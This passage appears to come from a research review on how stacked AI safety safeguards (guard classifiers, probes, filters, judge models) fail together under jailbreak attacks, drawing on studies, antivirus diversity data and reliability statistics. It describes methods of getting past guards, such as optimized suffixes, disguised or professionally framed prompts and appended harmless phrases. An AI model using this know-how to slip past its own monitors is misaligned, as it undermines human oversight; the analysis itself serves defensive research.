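The guard classifier was the exception. With it in place, the second attack succeeded on 19% of attempts, compared with 3% for the first, even though the second made only a thirtieth as many tries. When attempts were matched by behavior and run, 55 succeeded only with the second attack and six only with the first. The guard had looked like the only safeguard worth keeping, but the second attack's 19% success rate against it was barely below the 22% with no safeguard. The refusal-priming prompt had no visible effect on the first attack but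 worked best against the second.

The finding about pairs also held under the second attack. Two runs against the bare model correlated at an average φ of 0.30, and only one of the fifteen pairs without the guard exceeded this, by 0.03. Both this control correlation and the pair correlations were about half as high as under the first attack, though the safeguards and the 100 behaviors were the same.

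Alotaibi and colleagues repeated the first attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, a model that refuses much more readily. With no safeguard, the attack succeeded on only 15% of behaviors. Successes were so rare that the correlation between runs against the bare model varied from 0.17 to 0.50, too widely to serve as a control. Difficulty explained 34% of the association, compared with 71% on Vicuna by the same method.

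The six-member stack without the guard again did worse than separate tests suggested, with the attack succeeding on 6.3% of behaviors instead of the estimated 1.3%. The priming prompt alone would have done about as well, at 5.3%. The full stack of seven stopped all 300 attempts, which is compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 1%, but it also refused every harmless request in both test sets.

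Two other results from Llama 2 show how block rates and unprotected success rates can be misread. The middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts but barely lowered the attack's success rate, because nearly all of the blocked prompts would have failed anyway. In a separate comparison, the search succeeded on 50% of behaviors with the perturbation aggregator in place but on only 15% with no safeguard. Most of that difference arose because the search against the aggregator found stronger prompts, which also worked on the unprotected model 42% of the time. The 15% figure therefore understated what this attacker could do to the unprotected model.

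Both target models are small and old by current standards, and the attacks used single prompts, not long conversations or instructions hidden in text an agent reads. The method also needs safeguards that fail fairly often, because a safeguard that almost never fails gives too little variation to measure how its failures correlate with others. The strongest safeguards are therefore the hardest to study this way.

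### Inputs that guards had caught before

In the earlier calculations, an attacker raised the joint miss rate by sending more of the hard requests already found in natural traffic. Attackers can also make an easy request hard. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five of the strongest guard models in its benchmark. The researchers selected harmful inputs that all five had caught, then added text optimized to make a guard judge them safe.

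| Guard model | Altered inputs missed, average over domains |
|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (5B) | 92.8% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| LLM Guard | 64.5% |
| WildGuard | 19.8% |

The inputs were selected so that all five guards caught them before the alteration. The joint miss rate therefore started at zero, and its rise cannot be expressed as a multiple. In the Eckhardt–Lee model's terms, the inputs were easy, at least for these five guards, but the alteration made most of them hard for four of the five. The 100-fold limit in the two-class example does not apply to an attacker who can do this, because that limit came from the natural share of hard requests.

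Kang and colleagues report a miss rate for each guard but no joint rate. If all the guards received the same altered inputs, the separate rates still limit what the joint rate could be. Granite Guardian and MDJudge 2 must both have missed at least 70.4% of the inputs, because their miss rates of 92.8% and 77.6% add up to 170.4%, which is 70.4 points over 100%. For all five guards, the joint miss rate could be anywhere from zero to 19.8%. Multiplying the five average rates gives 6.2%, but the separate results don't show whether the true joint rate is higher or lower.

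The upper limit on how often all five guards fail together depends entirely on WildGuard's miss rate, which varied from 3.6% on finance inputs to 35.6% on inputs about European data protection law. The limit would therefore be much lower in some domains than in others.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) counted joint misses in a small experiment. An attack on one classifier produced 49 inputs that it wrongly scored as safe. Llama Guard, a second classifier that the attack did not target, missed 12 of the 49 (24%). The best of the other classifiers that Leong tried as the second classifier missed three. When the attack targeted two classifiers at once, both scored the input as safe for 11 of 20 prompts.

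The 24% and 55% figures are not directly comparable. The 24% is a share of inputs that had already beaten the first classifier, while the 55%, from the test where the attacker targeted both classifiers, is a share of all the prompts tried. In that second test, the two classifiers were also closely related versions of one model, and the attacker had full access to both. The results still confirm that a second classifier helps most against an attacker who does not know about it.

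### Comparing results with and without an attacker

The next table shows that the studies so far do not provide the ideal result, which would be a single factor by which an attack multiplies the joint miss rate.

| Study | Inputs | What counts as a failure | How often the safeguards fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang, Haiku and Opus | Agent actions, no attacker | Judge neither stops the action nor refers it to a human | 5.2% |
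| Alotaibi and colleagues, six safeguards | Prompts optimized against the stack | Model gives a harmful answer | 57% |
| Alotaibi and colleagues, seven safeguards | Prompts optimized against the stack | Model gives a harmful answer | 2% |
| Kang and colleagues, five guards | Altered inputs that all had caught before | Guard calls the input safe | Between 0% and 20% |
| Leong, two related classifiers | Prompts optimized against both | Both scores fall below the threshold | 55% |

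The rates of coincident failure with and without an attacker cannot be meaningfully compared, because they come from different safeguards, requests and definitions of failure. Dividing by the 5.2% rate without an attacker would suggest that attacks make coincident failure eleven times as common if the rate under attack is 57%, but less than half as common if it is 2%. Correlations are just as hard to compare. The φ values of 0.49 to 0.65 under attack are somewhat higher than Yang's median of 0.43 for judges without an attacker, but an attack on Vicuna with no safeguards gave 0.62.

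Even a single attack's reported success rate depends heavily on how researchers count successes. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, point out that some studies report the average success rate per attempt, others the share of harmful goals achieved at least once in several attempts, and others the share achieved by at least one of several variants of an attack. A goal with a 20% chance of success per attempt counts as 20% under the first definition, but after ten independent attempts it has an 89% chance of counting as a success under the second.

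In their own test, they sent 100 harmful requests to a Vicuna model without any attack and counted a request as successful if any attempt worked. The success rate rose from 58% with five attempts to 98% with eighty. Alotaibi and colleagues sent requests from JailbreakBench to a Vicuna model, also without an attack, and found a success rate of 7%. The two teams used different graders, settings and numbers of attempts, so part of any difference between their results comes from their methods rather than the safeguards. Luo and Han add that most earlier studies tested defenses in isolation, so those studies provide no rate of joint failure to compare.

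A clean comparison would run the same stack of safeguards on natural traffic and on attacks, and count joint misses the same way for both. The closest data are the blocking decisions that Alotaibi and colleagues recorded on Vicuna, because the safeguards and the 100 behaviors stayed the same. On the plain requests, the middle-layer probe missed 11 of 100 and the early-layer probe missed 79, so at most 11% got past both. On the 800 optimized prompts, both probes missed 770, or 96%. The joint miss rate therefore rose at least 8.7-fold.

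The likelihood filter and the guard classifier missed the same prompt about as often under attack as on plain requests. The filter blocked none of the plain requests and the guard missed two of them, so both missed 2%, compared with 1.75% of the optimized prompts. Most of the optimized prompts came from searches against other safeguards, so they were a mild test of the guard. Under the second attack, the guard must have missed at least 19% of prompts, because that many produced harmful answers. That is more than nine times its miss rate on plain requests.

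One experiment thus gives multiples from about one to about nine, depending on the pair of safeguards and the attack. The baseline for these multiples is artificial, because the plain requests come from a benchmark of clearly harmful requests rather than natural traffic. Part of the attack's effect also came from defeating the model's own training rather than getting past the safeguards. Vicuna without safeguards gave harmful answers to 7% of the plain requests and 74% of the optimized ones.

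## Does separate labeling or separate development help under attack?

A classifier can miss a harmful request because the people who labeled its training data marked similar requests as harmless. A second team working separately may not make that mistake, and a classifier trained on its labels would then catch the request. Separate labeling doesn't remove other causes of misses. Odd wording can make both classifiers miss a request. If both start from the same pretrained base model, they share its weaknesses, such as a language it handles poorly. And if the company's content policy leaves out a type of harm, both teams will follow the policy and label it harmless.

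To express this with two difficulty functions, we can split each into a shared part and a part that comes from one team's labels:

θ_A(x) = s(x) + a(x) and θ_B(x) = s(x) + b(x).

Here s(x) is the chance of a miss from shared causes, and a(x) and b(x) are the extra chances from each team's labeling errors. The covariance, which sets how far natural joint misses exceed the independence prediction, becomes

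Cov(θ_A, θ_B) = Var(s) + Cov(s, a) + Cov(s, b) + Cov(a, b).

If the labeling errors are unrelated to each other and to the shared causes, only Var(s) remains. For two classifiers trained on team A's labels, the same assumption gives Var(s) + Var(a), so hiring a second team removes Var(a). In practice, a second team may remove less, because labelers with similar backgrounds will make some of the same errors.

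An attacker can still use the inputs that produce Var(s). Where s(x) is high, the probability that both classifiers miss x is at least s(x)², however different their labels are. In the four-class example, only 0.2% of natural requests were hard for both safeguards, but those requests account for 87% of the covariance, and an attacker can choose to send only those.

Separate labeling protects against this attacker only if no request is hard for both classifiers. This was true when an invented classifier weak on weapons was paired with one weak on fraud. No request had more than a 0.6% chance of getting past both, so an attacker could gain nothing by choosing between the topics. Protection under attack depends on the largest value of θ_A(x)θ_B(x) that the attacker can find.

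### Antivirus engines from competing companies

Rival antivirus companies are far more separate than two labeling teams, with different staff, code and lists of known malware. If separate development protects against attackers, malware designed to evade one company's product should often be caught by another's.

Gashi, Stankovic and colleagues (2009), in *An Experimental Study of Diversity with Off-The-Shelf AntiVirus Engines*, collected 1,599 malicious Windows programs that decoy computers had caught in 2008. They sent each program daily, for about a month, to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many companies' engines. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Diversity for Security*, extended the analysis to larger groups of engines. Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013), in *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, repeated the experiment with malware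 from August 2012. Each file on each day counts as one test. The two later studies dropped engines that missed more than 10% of tests, because weak engines would have exaggerated the benefit of pairing.

| | 2008 malware | 2012 malware |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 1,599 | 922 |
| Engines tested | 32 | 42 |
| Engines kept | 26 | 35 |
| Miss rate of the best engine | 0.027% | 0.005% |
| Pairs that missed nothing | 25% | under 12% |
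| Groups of three that missed nothing | 52% | under 24% |
| Most engines that missed one file on the same day | 14 | 31 |

No engine caught everything in either year. On the 2008 malware, ten of the 26 engines missed between 1% and 10% of the tests, but no pair missed as many as 1%. In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) report that the average pair missed about a tenth as many tests as the average engine.

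The gain would have been larger if the engines had missed tests independently. The number of engines in each range of miss rates implies that the average engine missed less than 4.4% of the tests. With independent misses, the average pair would have missed less than 1/22 as many tests as the average engine.

The benefit also varied a lot between pairs. In some of the 496 possible pairs of the 32 engines that Gashi and colleagues studied, the weaker engine caught none of the tests that the stronger one missed. Of the 15 possible pairs of the six weakest engines, 14 still missed more than a tenth of the tests.

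Separate development clearly helped against one kind of mistake. Engines sometimes stopped detecting a file they had previously detected, probably because the company had deleted or changed a rule. In one case from 2008, two engines kept losing and regaining the ability to detect the same file, but there was only one day when both missed it. Companies rarely make such slips at the same time, so an attacker who wanted to exploit two at once would have to wait for them to coincide.

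Choosing better engines removed most of the misses but left a few files about as hard to detect as before. The 2012 report on the 2008 malware measured each file's difficulty as the share of engines that missed it, averaged over the days. With all 32 engines, the median difficulty was 0.11. With only the ten best, at least three-quarters of the files had a difficulty of practically zero, but the hardest were still above 0.5.

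On the 2012 malware, one file got past 31 of the 35 engines at the same time. Those 31 engines form 465 of the 595 possible pairs, so an attacker who had that file could have beaten 78% of all pairs without knowing which one a victim used. The file also largely explains why adding engines helped so slowly. If someone picks N of the 35 engines at random, the chance that all of them miss it is

C(31, N) / C(35, N),

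where C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from m. This chance is 11.4% for 14 engines and 9.3% for 15. Cukier and colleagues found that 90% of all groups caught everything once the groups had between 14 and 15 engines, which is where one such file would put the threshold.

Malware writers try to evade antivirus software. Of the 1,599 files from 2008, 1,054 turned up only once, probably because the malware rewrites itself with every copy, and these 1,054 belonged to 81 families. But the miss rates are for files that circulated on the internet at the time, not files chosen by testing them against a particular pair of engines. An attacker who tested files first would do better. The studies also covered only the part of each product that recognizes known malware, and they did not measure false alarms.

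The companies had some contact, because VirusTotal passes the files it receives to all of them. This probably reduced coincident failure, since a file that one engine caught could prompt the other companies to update theirs. Teams building AI safeguards may also do better to exchange the harmful requests their classifiers missed than to avoid all contact. Littlewood and Strigini's tailored diversity requires such an exchange.

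### Classifiers trained on different datasets

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) offers an early test of hate speech classifiers that share a base model but not their labels. It contains 3,728 deliberately tricky test cases, of which 2,563 are hateful. The hateful cases form 18 tests, each covering one type of expression, such as threats or slurs. Röttger and colleagues trained one version of the language model BERT on about 25,000 tweets collected by one research team (the Davidson dataset) and another on about 100,000 tweets from a different team (the Founta dataset). They also tested two commercial products, Google's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja.

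| Share of hateful cases missed | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 tests | 24.5% | 34.5% | 10.5% |
| Five tests with unusual spelling | 43% | 53% | 24% |
| The other 13 tests | 17% | 27% | 5% |

The same five tests were the hardest for both versions of BERT and for Perspective. Four of them use unusual spelling and the fifth uses slurs. The miss rates of the two BERT versions have a correlation of 0.93 across the 18 tests, weighted by number of cases. So at this coarse level, the two datasets produced difficulty functions of nearly the same shape.

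Röttger and colleagues give miss rates for each test but no joint miss rates. Multiplying the two BERT versions' overall miss rates gives an estimate that both miss 8.5% of the hateful cases. Multiplying within each test and then averaging gives 10.8%, because the same tests are hard for both. The true rate also depends on how much their misses overlap within each test, and could be anywhere from 1.8% to 24.4% given the published figures.

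A person who sent only cases from the hardest spelling test would do much better than that average. The BERT versions missed 56% and 62% of those cases, so at least 18.5% of the cases must have been missed by both. If their misses were independent within the test, both would have missed 35% of the cases, compared with 1% on the test that expresses hatred most plainly.

The training data did affect which groups the classifiers protected. Some test cases are identical except for the group they mention. The version trained on the Davidson data got 65% of these wrong when they mentioned women and 29% when they mentioned disabled people. For the version trained on the Founta data, the figures were 48% and 63%. These errors include false alarms. A second dataset can fill gaps like these, but both versions had trouble with unusual spelling. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the labelers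 because the datasets also contain different tweets.

SiftNinja had nearly the opposite profile and did best on slurs and most of the unusual spellings. But it missed 91% of hateful cases overall. Adding it to Perspective would have cut the miss rate only from 10.5% to about 8.5%, if the two tools' misses were independent within each test.

Current guard models have overlapping weaknesses too. Kang and colleagues scored guards on sixteen categories of content. WildGuard scored lowest in the same four categories as both versions of Granite Guardian, which comes from another developer. If the guards' weak categories were unrelated, the chance that two guards would share all four would be one in 1,820. *LongGuard* (2026) sorted 15 guards by how they fail on long inputs. The group whose detection collapsed completely includes both Google's ShieldGemma and WildGuard, although WildGuard is built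 on a model from Mistral.

Disguising the text of a prompt also works against guards from more than one developer. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guards and found that the F1 scores of even two of the strongest, YuFeng-XGuard and PolyGuard, fell to between 15% and 39% on such prompts. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100%. To count how often guards miss the same prompt, researchers would need every guard's decision on every input.

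Guards trained on different datasets can share a weakness if the datasets were built in the same way. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a short, harmless phrase to harmful responses. This changed the verdict to "harmless" for 16% to 38% of the responses for guards trained on two similarly built datasets, but for only 5% to 6% for guards trained on a dataset built differently. The guards also differ in their base models, so the datasets may not fully explain the gap. Still, a second labeling team would probably pass on the same weakness if it received examples produced in the same way.

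Guards from different companies may also share a base model. According to *GuardReasoner* (2025), Nvidia built its Aegis Guard by further training Meta's Llama Guard. *ThinkGuard* (2025) compared sample outputs from the two guards and found that they behave very similarly. The comparison used only a few examples, but it suggests that new training data may change an existing guard only a little.

### When only the labelers differ

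In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) came closest to changing only the labeling team. They had three separate groups of Americans rate the same 25,500 news comments for toxicity. One group was African American, one was LGBTQ, and one belonged to neither community. Five people from each group rated every comment, and all groups used the same instructions.

On about 12% of the comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ group differed from the third group's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The third group was stricter in some of these cases and more lenient in others. Of the comments with these large disagreements, 71% mentioned one of the two communities, compared with about half of those on which the groups agreed exactly. For threats and profanity, the groups differed this much on fewer than 1% of the comments.

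These figures probably overstate how much two ordinary labeling teams would differ. Goyal and colleagues chose the groups because they expected them to see the comments differently, while a company usually recruits both teams in the same way. Any two sets of five raters will also disagree on some comments by chance. Goyal and colleagues did not recruit another group in the same way as the third, so they could not measure how much of the disagreement was due to chance.

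Goyal and colleagues trained models on each rater group's labels and compared the models' scores on several test sets. Comparing scores does not give a joint miss rate. But they have published all 382,500 individual ratings, so other researchers could train one classifier per group and count joint misses, at least for toxic comments.

### The missing experiment

No study appears to have changed only the labeling team, kept the base model and inputs fixed, and counted joint misses with and without an attacker. Without one, nobody can say how much of the benefit of separate labeling remains under attack.

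For this experiment, researchers would have two teams label the same training requests under the same written policy, without contact between the teams. They would then train several classifiers on each team's labels, all from one base model but with different random starting points. They would compare same-team pairs, in which both classifiers learned from one team's labels, with mixed pairs, which have one classifier from each team. The same-team pairs are the control because they show how often two classifiers miss the same request when their labels are identical.

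The researchers would also have to set the blocking thresholds so that every classifier blocks the same share of harmless requests. Otherwise a strict team's classifier would seem to provide useful diversity when it merely blocks more of everything. Other people should decide which test requests are harmful, using a broader definition of harm than the policy's. If the test followed the policy, it would not count joint misses caused by the policy omitting a type of harm.

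Each pair would face three sets of harmful requests:

- natural requests from ordinary use
- requests selected because they got past the first classifier of the pair
- requests that an attacker develops against the two classifiers running together, with the same number of attempts for every pair

The natural set has to be large because joint misses are rare in it. If same-team and mixed pairs differed as much as the same-process and different-process pairs in the four-class example, 10,000 natural harmful requests would produce about 29 joint misses for a same-team pair and 8 for a mixed pair. With 1,000 requests, we would expect about three and one, and chance could easily reverse that difference. The attacked sets can be much smaller because joint misses are common in them.

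The results would show that separate labeling helps only on natural traffic if mixed pairs missed clearly fewer natural requests than same-team pairs but did no better on either attacked set, and if the attacker needed about as many attempts to beat either kind of pair. Finding no significant difference under attack would not be enough to show that the pairs perform about equally there. The whole confidence interval for the difference would have to lie within limits set in advance, as in Yang's test for independence.

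Results on requests that already beat one classifier could change the conclusion. Suppose a classifier trained on team B's labels stops many more of these requests than a second classifier trained on team A's labels, but mixed pairs are no harder to beat when the attacker can test both classifiers together. Separate labeling would then help against attackers who can practice on only one safeguard, and a company would have a reason to keep the other one private. If mixed pairs were also harder to beat when the attacker can test both, labeling errors would have to account for much of what attackers exploit.

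If mixed pairs did no better than same-team pairs even on natural requests, shared causes would account for nearly all the joint misses. A company would then do better to vary something other than the labelers, such as the base model, or to add a different kind of safeguard, such as the rule layer that Yang paired with judge models.

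## What does a reliability estimate from natural traffic say about a system under attack?

A company can estimate how often its own two safeguards miss together without running that experiment. Reviewers take a random sample of natural traffic and pick out the harmful requests, and the company counts how many of those get past both safeguards. If none of n harmful requests does, the true joint miss rate may still be above zero, so the company reports an upper bound. The usual 95% bound is the rate q at which n requests in a row would have only a 5% chance of producing no joint miss:

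(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

For large n, q is close to 3/n, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. The bound is therefore about 1% for 300 harmful requests and 0.1% for 3,000. One joint miss among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to 1.6%.

Nuclear engineers use the same calculation. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, report that the computer-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B reactor was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per thousand emergencies. They list the conditions that the safety standard IEC 61508 sets for such a claim. The tests must be independent and have the same distribution as the inputs in operation, the testers must be able to detect every failure, and more than 100 tests must run without a failure.

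Detecting every failure is easier when testing a reactor than when testing AI safeguards, because every simulated emergency should shut the reactor down. Reviewers of AI requests have to decide which ones are harmful, and no alert flags those that both safeguards let through. If 1% of natural requests are harmful, reviewers must read about 30,000 to find 300 harmful ones. If they recognize only half of the harmful requests that get past both safeguards, the 1% bound on the joint failure rate becomes 2%.

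An attack breaks the condition that test inputs and operational inputs come from the same distribution. In *Statistical Assessment of SW With Deliberate Unreliability for a SIL requirement*, Ladkin (2015) agreed with a member of an engineers' mailing list who suggested that such statistics would not hold in a hostile environment, writing that "the analysis is moot" if people can skew the inputs and we expect them to.

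### Three hard requests in a sample of 300

In the two-class example, 1% of natural harmful requests are hard, so a sample of 300 contains about three of them. For a pair of safeguards with the average joint miss rate of 0.26%, the chance that the sample contains no joint miss is

(1 − 0.0026)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.46.

With a true joint miss rate of 0.26% on natural traffic, a company has a 46% chance of seeing no joint misses in its sample and reporting an upper bound of about 1%. That bound is correct for natural traffic, but the joint miss rate on hard requests is 25%, about 25 times the bound.

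The bound limits an average in which hard requests count for only 1%, and an attacker can change that share. Three hard requests without a joint miss are very weak evidence on their own, because at 95% confidence they rule out only joint miss rates above 63% on such requests.

Even with ten million harmful requests from natural traffic, the company would only know the natural rate of 0.26% more precisely, and the rate on hard requests would still be 96 times as high. *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (Bishop, 2002) calls the dependence of reliability estimates on one usage profile one of the main problems with reliability testing.

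### Reweighting by type of request

Littlewood and Strigini's method for recalculating the joint miss rate for a new mix works only if the sample contains enough requests of each type. A sample of 10,000 natural harmful requests contains about 100 hard ones, and about 25 of those get past both safeguards. The estimated joint miss rate on hard requests is therefore 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from 17% to 35%. For a mix with 80% hard requests, the company would predict a joint miss rate between 14% and 28%, where the true rate is 20%.

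Precision falls quickly for rarer types. If a type makes up 0.2% of harmful requests, like the overlap in the four-class example, the sample contains about 20 of them. Five joint misses among those 20 would be compatible with any rate from 9% to 49%. If the type makes up one request in 100,000, the sample has only a 10% chance of containing even one.

The types must also separate hard requests from easy ones. Suppose the company sorts requests by topic, but requests are hard because of their wording, and hard ones make up 1% of every topic. Each topic then has a joint miss rate of 0.26%, and so does every mix of topics. The reweighted estimate would seem robust to changes in traffic, but an attacker who used the difficult wording would get 25% of requests through.

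Sorting prompts by type can still reveal large differences. *aiXamine* (2026), a test suite for language models, found a 47-point gap between categories in its jailbreak resistance test, so the overall score depends heavily on how many prompts come from each category.

Another way to reweight is by who sends the requests. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, model a population of users in which a fraction η are attackers, and estimate the overall rate of successful attacks as η times the success rate among attackers. Adding the harmful requests of ordinary users gives

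joint miss rate = (1 − η) × natural rate + η × rate under attack,

where η is now the attackers' share of harmful requests. In the two-class example, if 1% of harmful requests come from attackers who send only hard ones, the joint miss rate nearly doubles, from 0.26% to 0.51%. Natural traffic from before the attack supplies only the first term.

The second term may need to be remeasured for each kind of attack. Wang and colleagues estimated success rates from a safety classifier's internal activity, using a conversion factor they had measured on labeled examples of one attack. When they applied the same factor to a different attack, the estimate was off by about 42%. Remeasuring the factor on the new attack reduced the error to 2.9%.

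### A confidence bound for a different profile

Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what a test without failures can support when the system later faces a different mix of inputs. Suppose the testers ran nᵢ tests on class i, which will make up a share pᵢ of the inputs in operation, and let qᵢ be the unknown failure rate in that class. For a confidence level of 1 − α, they keep every set of failure rates under which a clean test would have had a probability of at least α:

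(1 − q₁)^n₁ × (1 − q₂)^n₂ × … ≥ α.

Since (1 − q)ⁿ is never larger than e^(−qn), all of these sets also satisfy

n₁q₁ + n₂q₂ + … ≤ ln(1/α).

The failure rate in operation is the sum of pᵢqᵢ. To find its highest possible value, we can treat ln(1/α) as a budget and spend it where it does the most damage, on the class with the most use per test. This gives

bound = max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α).

If the tests contain the same mix of classes as operation, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/N for every class, where N is the total number of tests, and the bound is the usual one of about 3/N at 95% confidence. Otherwise the bound is multiplied by S, the largest ratio of a class's share in operation to its share of the tests.

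In their worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes, with only six tests in the rarest one. The 95% bound is 0.1% if operation matches the tests. If the rarest class then grows from 0.2% of inputs to 10.2%, S is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%, or 4.0% without the approximation. In effect, only about 59 of the 3,000 tests still count. An older formula by Ehrenberger, which averages over the classes instead of taking the worst one, gives only 0.6% here and is therefore unsafe. (Bishop and Povyakalo print 0.2% for it, apparently because they left out the factor ln(1/α).)

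The same method corrects the misleading bound in the two-class example. Suppose the company tested 297 easy requests and three hard ones without a joint miss, and attackers then send a mix that is 80% hard. S is 80, so the bound rises from 1% to 80%, or to 51% without the approximation. The true joint miss rate for this mix is 20%, so the new bound is valid but very loose.

Bishop and Povyakalo recommend adding tests in the rare classes. In their example, 300 extra tests in the rarest class keep the bound at 0.22% even if any one class grows by ten percentage points. With 300 extra tests in every class, the original 0.1% bound still holds. An attacker can send only inputs from the weakest class, so a company that wants a 1% bound for every possible mix needs about 300 tests in each class with no joint misses, or 6,000 for twenty classes.

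The two-class safeguards would fail this stricter test almost immediately, because 16 hard requests have a 99% chance of including a joint miss. The formula no longer applies after a joint miss. Nuclear engineers would correct the software and restart the tests, but a company that kept its safeguards unchanged would have to go back to estimating a rate for each class.

Extra tests have the same limits as reweighting, because attackers can still invent a new class of inputs or choose the inputs within an existing class that the safeguards handle worst. A new class is untested, so its joint miss rate could be anything up to 100%.

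### Ceilings on difficulty

The company could apply the limit θ(hi)² on an average pair's joint miss rate (25% in the two-class example) without a list of classes, but it would have to justify a value for θ(hi), the difficulty of the hardest input. Bishop and Strigini concede that nobody has a credible way to estimate difficulty values for a specific safety system.

They suggest two starting points, neither of which works well for classifiers. The first is that θ(hi) cannot exceed the probability that a program contains any fault. This bound is useful for a short program that may well have no faults, but a trained classifier almost certainly misses something, so its bound is close to 1. The second is to assume that a demand is harder if the program needs more logic to handle it. In data on 96 programs for industrial controllers, the number of faults grew roughly in proportion to program size.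 But a neural network puts nearly every request through the same computation, so a developer cannot measure how much logic each request needs.

A developer could instead train twenty classifiers by the same process and count how many of them miss each request in a sample. This would measure difficulty directly, but only for the sampled requests. If the hardest of these has a difficulty of 0.5 and an attacker finds a request with a difficulty of 0.9, both classifiers in an average pair will miss the new request 81% of the time, compared with 25% for the hardest sampled one.

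### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of many future queries will be from a much smaller sample. They do not wait for a failure. For each query, they measure the probability p that the model produces the harmful output, which may be tiny, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

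They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores the logarithm of this share often falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it. One query in n exceeds the score at which S(ψ) = 1/n, which is ψ = −(log n + b)/a.

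Tests of this method on several Claude models used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries requesting dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, and the share was 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

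To apply Jones and colleagues' forecasting method to a pair of safeguards, a developer could score each harmful request by the probability that both safeguards miss it. The forecast would still assume that the sample and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues modeled attackers who do not adapt, and they note that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. The method therefore extends an estimate only to more queries of the same kind.

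The forecast can fail even without an attacker if the sample lacks a rare type of input. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts that a moderation system had marked as toxic. The quantity forecast was the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. For all eleven models, the forecast from 44 prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst size, the true value was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

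In the two-class example, a sample of 44 harmful requests has a 64% chance of containing no hard ones. In that case, a line fitted to the sample's highest scores would describe only the easy requests. Larger samples make this less likely. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 prompts, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five measures they examined.

They also tested a deliberate mismatch between the sample and the later prompts, using a model that had to keep a password secret. When the sample contained only the mildest attempts to extract the password and the later prompts were of the other types, the squared error of the forecast rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast greatly reduced the error, but the training needed examples of the later prompts, which a defender usually doesn't have for an attack that hasn't been invented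 yet.

Even a small change in the inputs can invalidate a forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions can be arbitrarily similar by standard measures and still have worst cases that differ without limit, if the deployment is large enough. A company therefore cannot prove that a forecast still applies by showing that its traffic looks almost the same as before.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without trying to defeat the models under test. For one question, the most effective rewording raised the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

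Angell and colleagues could predict the worst cases among questions they had held back. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, so most of the held-back questions probably closely resembled questions in the sample. This is good evidence that forecasts work for new questions from the same source, but the study did not test questions from a different source.

They also found that trying each question only once underestimates how many harmful questions a model will answer when its answers are sampled repeatedly. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful questions harmfully when it gave its single most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. The second measurement is the one that applies to an attacker who can resend a request.

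### Ten guard models on published and new prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new prompts. Most of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting, such as research or a corporate security test. Qwen3Guard classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Among the nine models for which Young gives both figures, it ranked first on the public prompts and fifth on the new ones.

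These accuracy figures exaggerate the difference for some models because the published set included about 500 harmless prompts, which most of the guards handled well, while the new set had only ten. The last two columns of the table show roughly how many harmful prompts each guard failed to flag, based on Young's totals. These estimates are ranges because Young does not report results for the ten harmless prompts separately.

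| Guard model | Accuracy, published | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts not flagged, published | Harmful prompts not flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 51–53% | 70–78% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 78–79% | 73–81% |

The smaller share of harmless prompts in the new set could explain Llama Guard 3 8B's entire fall in accuracy, because it missed nearly four-fifths of the harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard's decline is real, because its miss rate was six to eight times as high on the new prompts as on the published ones. A company that had relied on the published score would have badly misjudged the model.

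Young suggests that some guards may have seen the public prompts during training, but the new prompts may also be harder. Young wrote only a few of them, with attack styles in mind that seemed likely to succeed. Most of the harmful prompts in the public set are known jailbreaks, so that set isn't natural traffic either. The comparison shows that a score on one set of inputs can be a poor guide to the score on another, but it doesn't show how far a score on natural traffic would fall under attack.

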